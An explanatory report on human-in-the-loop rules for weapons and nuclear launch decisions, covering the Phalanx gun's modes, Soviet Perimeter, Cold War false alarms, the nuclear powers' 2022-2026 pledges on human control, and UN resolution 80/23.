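# Human-in-the-loop rules for lethal and nuclear decisions, and whether international agreements can make them binding

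## What "human in the loop" means and what makes a rule binding

A human-in-the-loop rule requires that a person, not a machine, make a particular decision. Soldiers and diplomats use the phrase mostly for decisions to kill, from firing a weapon at a given target to launching nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in one form or another, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), which collects these statements, describes the consensus as broad but loose. The states have not agreed on definitions or on limits to the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are holding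 no talks on how to enforce the principle. No treaty yet requires that a person make the decision to use other weapons either.

### One gun in three arrangements

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that many warships carry as their last defence against anti-ship missiles. Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the US Navy automated it because the threats it deals with are seconds from impact, and a person can't react fast enough. Sailors operate it from a control panel and can set it to manual or automatic.

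In manual mode, the gun's computer identifies an incoming threat and recommends firing, but an operator must fire the gun. The human is in the loop because the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the specific target. In automatic mode, the computer selects the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. If a sailor watches the panel and can stop the firing, the human is on the loop. If nobody is watching, the human is out of the loop, even though the gun and its software are the same.

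This kind of supervision leaves very little time. In automatic control, the gun ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the distance between those points in about 18 seconds and would hit the ship 12 seconds later. A sailor checking six threats before the gun fires therefore has about three seconds for each.

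The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. This category includes fire-and-forget missiles. An operator has to choose the target but doesn't have to steer the missile after launch, so some analysts find the phrase "human in the loop" misleading because it suggests that someone controls the weapon until impact. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx in automatic mode meets that definition even when a sailor is ready to switch it off.

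### Where in an attack a rule could require a person

Officers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Sensors detect an object, then a person or a computer identifies it, tracks it, selects it as a target and decides to engage. The weapon fires, and someone assesses the result. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, use a shorter military scheme (observe, orient, decide, act) and point out that a machine can be more independent at some stages than at others. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets automatically with motion detectors, but its movement and trigger are not autonomous.

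A rule that required a person at every step would outlaw most radar-guided weapons, so drafters have to choose which steps require one. The International Committee of the Red Cross chose selecting targets and attacking them, which it called the critical functions. A rule could also apply earlier, by making a commander set the area, duration and types of target before anyone switches the weapon on, or later, by guaranteeing a person the power to abort. It could also apply when targets are identified, as in a bill that three members of the US House introduced in July 2026. The bill would require commanders to confirm AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

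Planning comes even earlier, and the Pentagon relied heavily on AI decision-support systems to plan strikes during the 2026 war in Iran, according to a defence analyst cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CNN reported that American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. A rule that covers only the final approval therefore leaves the use of AI in earlier steps unrestricted. For example, the sailor at the Phalanx panel in manual mode approves a target that software has already found, identified and recommended.

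### The launch decision and the rest of NC3

The same problem is larger in nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and carry launch orders, but states draw its boundaries differently. According to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the term refers primarily to software and applications for command systems in China, while the American definition covers a whole infrastructure. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that US doctrine strictly separates the exercise of presidential authority (NC2) from the means of exercising it (NC3), though many writers conflate the two. Shanahan lists five functions. The examples of AI in the right-hand column below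 are illustrations, and none of them takes the launch decision away from a person.

| Function | What it covers | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Scheduling maintenance and patrols |
| Planning | Developing and changing plans for using the weapons | Proposing and ranking targets |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Detecting launches in satellite and radar data |
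| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on whether to use the weapons | Summarising intelligence and recommending options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Routing orders and checking that they arrived |

A promise that only a human will decide to launch covers just one moment in the fourth row. Warning software could mistake a sensor fault for forty missiles, and planning software could then list a full retaliatory strike as the first option. If the president reads the screen and orders the strike, a human has made the decision as promised, but the promise has not prevented an order based on a false alarm.

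Time pressure makes such a case more plausible. Some states keep the option to launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has exploded. That can leave minutes for the whole process, and states that border each other may have less. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. People under such pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

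It is hard to tell from outside how far AI has already entered these functions. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces had spoken of introducing AI to automate some routine operations. The two statements are compatible if the Russian work belongs to force management or ordinary administration, so whether they conflict depends on where one draws the boundary of NC3. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them. Shanahan worries most about these feeder systems, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

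Some nuclear pledges cover both the launch decision and actions "critical to informing" it. Taken literally, that phrase would include much of situation monitoring, but Su and colleagues find that states have not yet specified which actions they mean.

### Meaningful control or appropriate judgment

For weapons in general, the argument is about how much a person must know and do. Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control, which means that a person has enough information, time and authority to decide. A 2024 report by the UN secretary-general is more specific. As Su and colleagues summarize it, operators need sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to limit targets, duration, area and scale, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system.

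The United States prefers a looser standard. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires such weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that this wording, which the Pentagon kept in its latest revision, has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The standard does not require anyone to approve each attack. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon, and a commander can meet the standard by deciding how, when, where and why to use the system.

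American diplomats defended this at the Geneva talks. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, they argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations has control but exercises little judgment. On this view, a commander who thinks hard before activating an autonomous weapon may exercise more judgment than a tired operator who approves every strike. Washington also has practical motives. Autonomous weapons could keep working where an enemy jams communications, and ships need guns that fire without waiting for permission. The Pentagon therefore doesn't require its special senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden attack, and the July 2026 House bill exempts missile defence.

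The drawback is vagueness. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities that date from the directive's first version in 2012. "Meaningful" is also imprecise. Russian officials call human control an important constraint, but they oppose writing "meaningful human control" and several rival phrases into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly.

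The Phalanx in automatic mode might pass under both standards, because it fires only at fast objects close to the ship and the crew can switch it off. The standards give different results for something like a drone that circles a town for hours looking for vehicles to hit. A commander could judge its release appropriate, even though the person who released it might not know who was standing next to the vehicle when the drone struck. The United States sets itself a stricter rule for nuclear weapons than it accepts elsewhere, requiring a human in the loop in all cases, so it does not object to fixed requirements on principle.

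### Policy, promise and treaty

A state that adopts any of these rules as national policy answers only to itself. An officer who breaks the policy may face discipline and a programme may lose its approval, but the government can also waive or rewrite it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. National law is harder to undo because the legislature has to change it and can investigate or withhold money in the meantime. But it gives foreign governments no rights, so China would have no legal ground for complaint if the United States repealed every statute on the subject.

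A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later, is another. A government that breaks such a promise loses credibility, and other governments may protest or drop their own restraint, but they cannot claim that it has violated international law. A new government may also stop repeating the promise.

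A binding agreement, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, creates legal duties for the states that join it. If a state violates the agreement, the injured states can demand that it stop, and after a serious breach the law of treaties lets them suspend or end their own obligations. They can also go to court if the violator has accepted a court's jurisdiction. No police force enforces these duties, and the UN Security Council could not act against China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, because each of them holds a veto. Whether a state performs its legal duty therefore depends on what other states can find out and on what it stands to gain.

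### Verification and self-enforcement

Verification means gathering evidence that another state is keeping an agreement and judging whether that evidence is enough. For missiles and silos, much of the evidence comes from counting, but a rule about who decides offers little to count. A Phalanx looks the same in a photograph whichever mode it is in, and an inspector who watched the crew use manual mode all week would not know which mode they used the day after. Inside NC3, the relevant evidence is in software, staff procedures and people's habits under stress, and states keep the structure of these systems opaque.

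A self-enforcing agreement needs no outside enforcer because each side would be worse off if it broke the agreement. The harm can come from the other side's response, which requires the other side to notice the breach, or from the breach itself, in which case secrecy does not help the violator. A pact to keep ships' guns in manual mode would not be self-enforcing, since a captain with a missile 18 seconds away gains by switching to automatic whatever the enemy does. A pact against automatic nuclear launch looks more promising, because a state that secretly broke it would risk starting a nuclear war over its own false alarm. But states also fear responding too slowly, and Su and colleagues expect nuclear states to move towards deeper use of AI because they want to operate at machine speed.

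The United States and the Soviet Union made binding agreements about conduct in 1972, on incidents at sea, and in 1989, on dangerous military activities. Su and colleagues propose these as models for AI. But each side can see the other's ships and aircraft manoeuvre, while it cannot see how the other decides to launch. The central question is whether a rule about who makes that decision can hold between rivals who cannot see each other's procedures.

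## Automatic retaliation and false alarms in the Cold War

During the Cold War, no agreement required the United States or the Soviet Union to leave the launch decision to a person, and neither could inspect the other's procedures. Both still kept people in charge, but they had more trouble deciding what should happen if an attack killed those people before they could give the order. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that the United States gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, a system of sensors, a bunker and radio-carrying rockets that could pass on a launch order after Moscow was destroyed. Specialists still disagree about whether Perimeter could have given the order without a person.

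### The fear of losing the leadership

A decapitating strike aims to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Dead Hand, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear such a strike in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. A Pentagon contractor later interviewed former Soviet officials and officers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all of those interviewed had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

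Soviet war plans made the problem worse because retaliation depended on someone surviving an attack to order it, and on the order getting through. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it. Their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough, and satellites would not have added much time. They chose instead to ride out an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. One Soviet document was based on the assumption that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

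Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating protected the Soviet Union against false alarms but left it vulnerable to a strike that destroyed its leadership before it could order a response. Perimeter was supposed to make retaliation possible even after such a strike, without bringing back the risk of launching on a false alarm. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), argues that the Soviets built it partly "to deter themselves". A leader who knew that retaliation would follow in any case had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

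### How Perimeter was designed to work

The Russian government has confirmed little beyond the system's existence. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites the defence ministry's website for its introduction in 1986 and a 2011 newspaper interview in which the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces said that it was still on duty. Most of the detail comes from Blair's interviews with unnamed designers and operators and from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build the system. Their accounts, with Podvig's, give roughly this sequence:

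1. In a crisis, the top leadership switches the system on. Podvig believes that the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would have had to confer first. They would then send a "preliminary command", without which the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The command also authorises a reserve command post to issue that order if certain conditions are met.
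2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which draws on Yarynich's account.
3. If the sensors detect explosions, the system tries to reach the political and military leaders. The reserve post may act only if both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post appear to be lost.
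4. Launch authority then passes to a hidden bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's reporting, describes one man with a launch button. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while electronic equipment composes the order and adds the unlock codes.
5. A buried antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 970 kilometres away. The rockets launch and fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which fire without any action by local crews.

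Blair says the Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile then flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and they looked like an unremarkable test. Tracking could not show who or what had ordered the second launch.

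The accounts differ most on the fourth step, which determines whether a human is in the loop. If the crew can refuse, a person still decides, though under terrible conditions. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, with a checklist in front of him and every sign that his country had just been destroyed. Yarynich could not say whether he would launch. If the crew only services the equipment, as Blair's wording suggests, the leaders make the last real decision when they switch the system on.

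### The fully automatic version

Soviet engineers designed a version that needed nobody in the bunker. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, described it to John Hines in September 1993 (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Surikov's team had connected seismic, light and radiation sensors to the command rockets, which would launch if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

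Korobushin, however, had told Hines a few months earlier that the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger and would switch it on only in a crisis. Other interviewees said the same. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, agreed with Surikov about the outcome. Burr and Savranskaya report him as saying that the Soviets had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them.

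In a 1985 document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary", according to the text in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website. Akhromeev had become chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so the complaint fits Surikov's story of a rejected design. The complaint would make little sense if such a system were already in service. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated in fully automated mode.

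That is probably right, but it rests on one memo and a few interviews with men recalling secret work years later, and the interviewers warned about selective memory. The Independent reported that when Blair published his account, other specialists thought it unlikely but not impossible. We can also infer little about the present from this evidence. In 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was, according to The Moscow Times (2020).

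Perimeter, the system the Soviets did build, lacked the notification that Belyakov wanted. This was a weakness because a retaliatory system can discourage a decapitating strike only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, partly because they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it, so the United States could not be deterred by it or object to it.

### Whether Russia has more reason to automate

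Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on arms control with Russia, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that automation offers the United States little. American commanders trust their people to carry out a launch order and have planned extensively for the loss of the president. He thinks Russia automated because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and its military is less professional. After a decapitating strike, they might prefer an automatic system.

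In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces. Podvig writes that only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. The episode is reassuring about the risk of accidental war, but it might have worried a Soviet planner who needed the centres to obey a real order during a nuclear attack.

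But distrust of the crews is a reason to bypass them, which the command rockets already did, not a reason to replace the officer who sends the order with a machine. Geography gives Russia a stronger motive to automate the order. The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States and found it harder to deploy submarines, so it relied more on land-based missiles, whose silos an enemy can find and target. Its leaders also kept launch authority more centralised, while the Americans could spread it among commanders. Despite having all these reasons to want the automatic trigger, the General Staff rejected it, according to the best available evidence.

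### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer, and displays at the main command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alarm within minutes.

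Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI in charge of combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in a war, so only someone who could look beyond that data would doubt it. His conclusion depends on where the false data enters the system. An AI that read only the contaminated computer would have been fooled, but one with separate links to each sensor could have checked the computer's data against the sensors, as the officers did. It still would not have known, as they did, that nothing in world politics pointed to war that morning.

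Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs those alarms from declassified records. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes into the alarm, the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. A minute later, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which received data from every warning sensor, reported that none had detected anything.

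That should have ended the matter, but the displays kept showing missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed. At 2:39 an officer at the Pentagon convened a conference of the command centres. NORAD judged the information false within a minute, but ten minutes after convening the conference, the officer raised it to the next level, which brings in more senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm lasted 33 minutes.

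A 47-cent chip caused the false alarm. To test the circuits, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, and the chip inserted the digit 2 at random. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault, the false numbers came back and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. This time the conference of command centres ended four minutes after the first false display, but the bomber force waited another 13 minutes before standing down. All these people were in the loop and had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they followed procedures written for an attack that could come at any moment.

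### Petrov and the satellites

The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when relations with the West were very tense. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the early-warning satellite command centre south of Moscow. He was a software engineer who spent much of his time adjusting the system's algorithms. The satellites had entered service in late 1982, before the system was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

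The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classed as a missile attack. The alarm went automatically to the next command centre and apparently up to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the picture from the satellites' sensors, which operators could also view, did not confirm a launch.

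Petrov reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension, and he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that the new system made mistakes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

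### Whether people saved the world

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* repeats the common view that Petrov's decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Several command centres stood between Petrov and the national leadership, and Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as real. If they had done so, the most serious step they could have taken was to issue the preliminary command, and they would then have waited for nuclear explosions.

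Relying on the Soviet decision to wait for explosions before retaliating assumes that leaders would have followed their procedures under pressure. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their systems could survive an attack and respond. Burr and Savranskaya note that pre-emption was never official doctrine and that Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His judgment helped, but Soviet safety did not depend on him alone. Waiting for explosions protected against a false satellite alarm whoever was on duty, and would also have stopped such an alarm from setting off Surikov's automatic trigger. The trigger carried a different risk, as RAND analysts treat a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main paths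 to an inadvertent nuclear war.

Survivorship bias makes it hard to judge from past false alarms how reliably people prevent mistaken launches. If an officer had confirmed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to study the case, so historians see almost only alarms that ended well. If people had a 90 percent chance of preventing a mistaken launch in each of five dangerous alarms, they would still have a 59 percent chance of preventing all five. Historians therefore can't tell from a clean record whether the people involved were right nine times in ten or almost never wrong.

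The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no log of false messages from its own computers, though it estimated that they occurred two or three times a year. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but almost no documents on them are available. Nobody has a comparable list of alarms that software correctly discarded before an officer saw them, so these cases can't show that people are more reliable than machines.

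People also caused some of the alarms, including the one in 1979, when someone loaded the tape. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East wanted to impress a visiting party official. Without telling his superiors, he ran training data on the live computer that simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and a higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm, most likely because nobody had passed Norway's advance notice to the radar operators.

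Unlike Petrov's admirers, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites saw human error as a reason to rely less on operators. They later removed the visual channel that let operators check the computer's findings, Ryabikhin writes. They argued that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and were subject to their emotions. An operator could still report that a warning looked wrong, but only after the system had sent it. No agreement obliged the Soviet Union to keep the check that Petrov had used, and an American satellite could not have detected its removal.

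## The nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in control, 2022 to 2026

By 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had publicly promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. These promises are political commitments, and their wording differs in important ways. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although "automatic" may mean only that officers would need no further order.

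### How the American pledge came about

The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress and led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In 2021 it recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect a crisis.

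Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested that the United States publicly state it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembers Pentagon officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The statement slipped into the Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out an administration's nuclear policy, perhaps because the Pentagon had bigger disputes to settle. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, recalls that nuclear specialists were busy with late and expensive weapons programmes and did not see what AI changed.

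If McGuire's account is right, the United States gave up very little by making the promise, because Pentagon officials had no plan to give the launch decision to a computer. That makes the promise easier to believe, but it also means that nobody has yet seen the government keep it when it had a reason to break it.

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, released in October 2022, committed the United States, "in all cases", to keeping a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The commitment appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation.

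Britain had already promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In August the United States, Britain and France promised, in a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Vaddi remembers the American pledge as coming first and the British and French pledges as following later that year, but the joint paper came out two months before the public US Nuclear Posture Review.

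### How Washington got a sentence from China

American diplomats then tried to get other states to adopt the wording. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the State Department's first draft of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI contained the sentence from the joint paper, but the published version does not. The dozens of states that have endorsed the declaration therefore made no pledge about nuclear weapons by doing so.

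The sentence appeared again in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, but the Arms Control Association records no endorsement by China, Russia or India.

China made a similar but shorter statement. Vaddi says that the United States worked for a couple of years to get it, and succeeded when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and both affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi would not call this an agreement, but by the standards of US-Chinese arms control he counts it as a win "when you get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting". McGuire adds that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

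To get that sentence, Washington accepted a weaker commitment than its own earlier pledge. The sentence omits the words about informing and executing decisions, so China could automate its warning systems, planning and transmission of orders without violating it, as long as a person made the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) notes that the two leaders also did not define how human control should work in practice.

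China's next statement was broader but vaguer. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 called it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" remain under human control. The stated purpose was to prevent unauthorised actions. This fits a worry about officers or software acting without the leadership's permission, which is a different problem from leaders relying too much on machines.

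### The statements of 2025 and 2026

Pakistan told the United Nations in 2025 that it supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

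Russia had previously written about human control of weapons with AI in general. Its national report to the 2026 NPT review addressed nuclear weapons specifically, stating that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role". It said that the highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight, and called this approach an "immutable constant", in an unofficial translation.

Russia could truthfully make that statement while running Perimeter, because its leaders' decision to switch the system on counts as oversight at the highest level. The Russian wording leaves open whether a person must still decide at the moment of launch.

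The Trump administration kept the American pledge in its own report to the review in May 2026 but slightly reworded it. The 2022 text required a human in the loop for all *actions critical to* informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 text requires one "for informing and executing the President's decisions", in all cases. Read strictly, the older wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer wording. The change is probably just an abbreviation. The same administration had joined Britain and France in repeating the longer wording at the United Nations in October 2025.

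France referred back to the August 2022 paper in its report. The table compares the pledges.

| Pledge | What it promises | Does it cover informing and executing? | Does it cover ending nuclear use? | Joint or unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | Not specified | Not specified | Unilateral |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | Yes | Not mentioned | Joint |
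| United States, October 2022 | A human in the loop for all critical actions | Yes | Yes | Unilateral |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Same formula as the August 2022 paper | Yes | Not mentioned | Joint |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use | No | No | Joint |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on use | No, but Pakistan endorsed the Seoul blueprint | Not mentioned | Unilateral |
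| China, November 2025 | Ultimate human responsibility and control of relevant weapons systems | Not specified | Not specified | Unilateral |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons under human control | No | Possibly, since the wording covers decisions in general | Unilateral |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop in all cases | Yes | Yes | Unilateral |
| Russia, May 2026 | A decisive role for human judgment in the nuclear field | Not specified | Not specified | Unilateral |
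| France, 2026 | Refers to the August 2022 paper | Yes | Not mentioned | Unilateral restatement |

Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is about the most that all seven states have accepted, and Russia's and China's own documents support even that only if read generously. Only the United States has explicitly promised to keep a person involved in ending nuclear use. Forces carrying out a plan need an order to stop, and a state that had automated the later stages might find it hard to honour a ceasefire.

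Not all the officials who worked on these pledges read them that broadly. McGuire insists that a human make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he told ChinaTalk, "all bets are off", and AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. His position is hard to reconcile with a text that applies "in all cases" and covers the end of a war as well as its start.

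Vaddi raises a related problem. A president might approve one option as a whole, and autonomous systems already in the region would then find their targets. The United States has no nuclear delivery system with that kind of autonomy, but Vaddi can imagine people seeing benefits in one 30 years from now. It is unclear whether the president's single approval would satisfy the pledge. American law has a clause requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, which suggests to Vaddi that commanders further down would also have to be in the loop. McGuire thinks limits on other autonomous weapons are hard to draw, but he would be comfortable with a clear line against fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems for the foreseeable future. He mentions Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, as one reason for American concern.

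### The General Assembly resolution on AI in NC3

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common demand. After consultations that began in July, it put forward a draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs:

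1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The policies should also put that principle into operation, and states should voluntarily inform relevant forums about them, without prejudice to national security.
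3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution uses the word "demands", but it is a non-binding recommendation. Mexico told delegates that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism. The preamble takes note of the pledges by China and the United States and by France and Britain.

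The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). An Arms Control Association news report gives the date as 6 November. The full Assembly adopted the draft on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

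No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it in both the committee and the Assembly, as did Argentina and Burundi. The Central African Republic also voted against it in the Assembly. China, India and Pakistan abstained in the committee, and RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, lists them among the abstentions in the Assembly. Every NATO member except the three with nuclear weapons abstained in the committee.

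France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2025), in a joint *Explanation of vote*, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, then restated their own pledge in full. The preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament, verification and reducing risk, not for early warning. Other governments shared the complaint but did not vote no. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia, another close American ally, also asked for more balance but voted in favour to signal demand for human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

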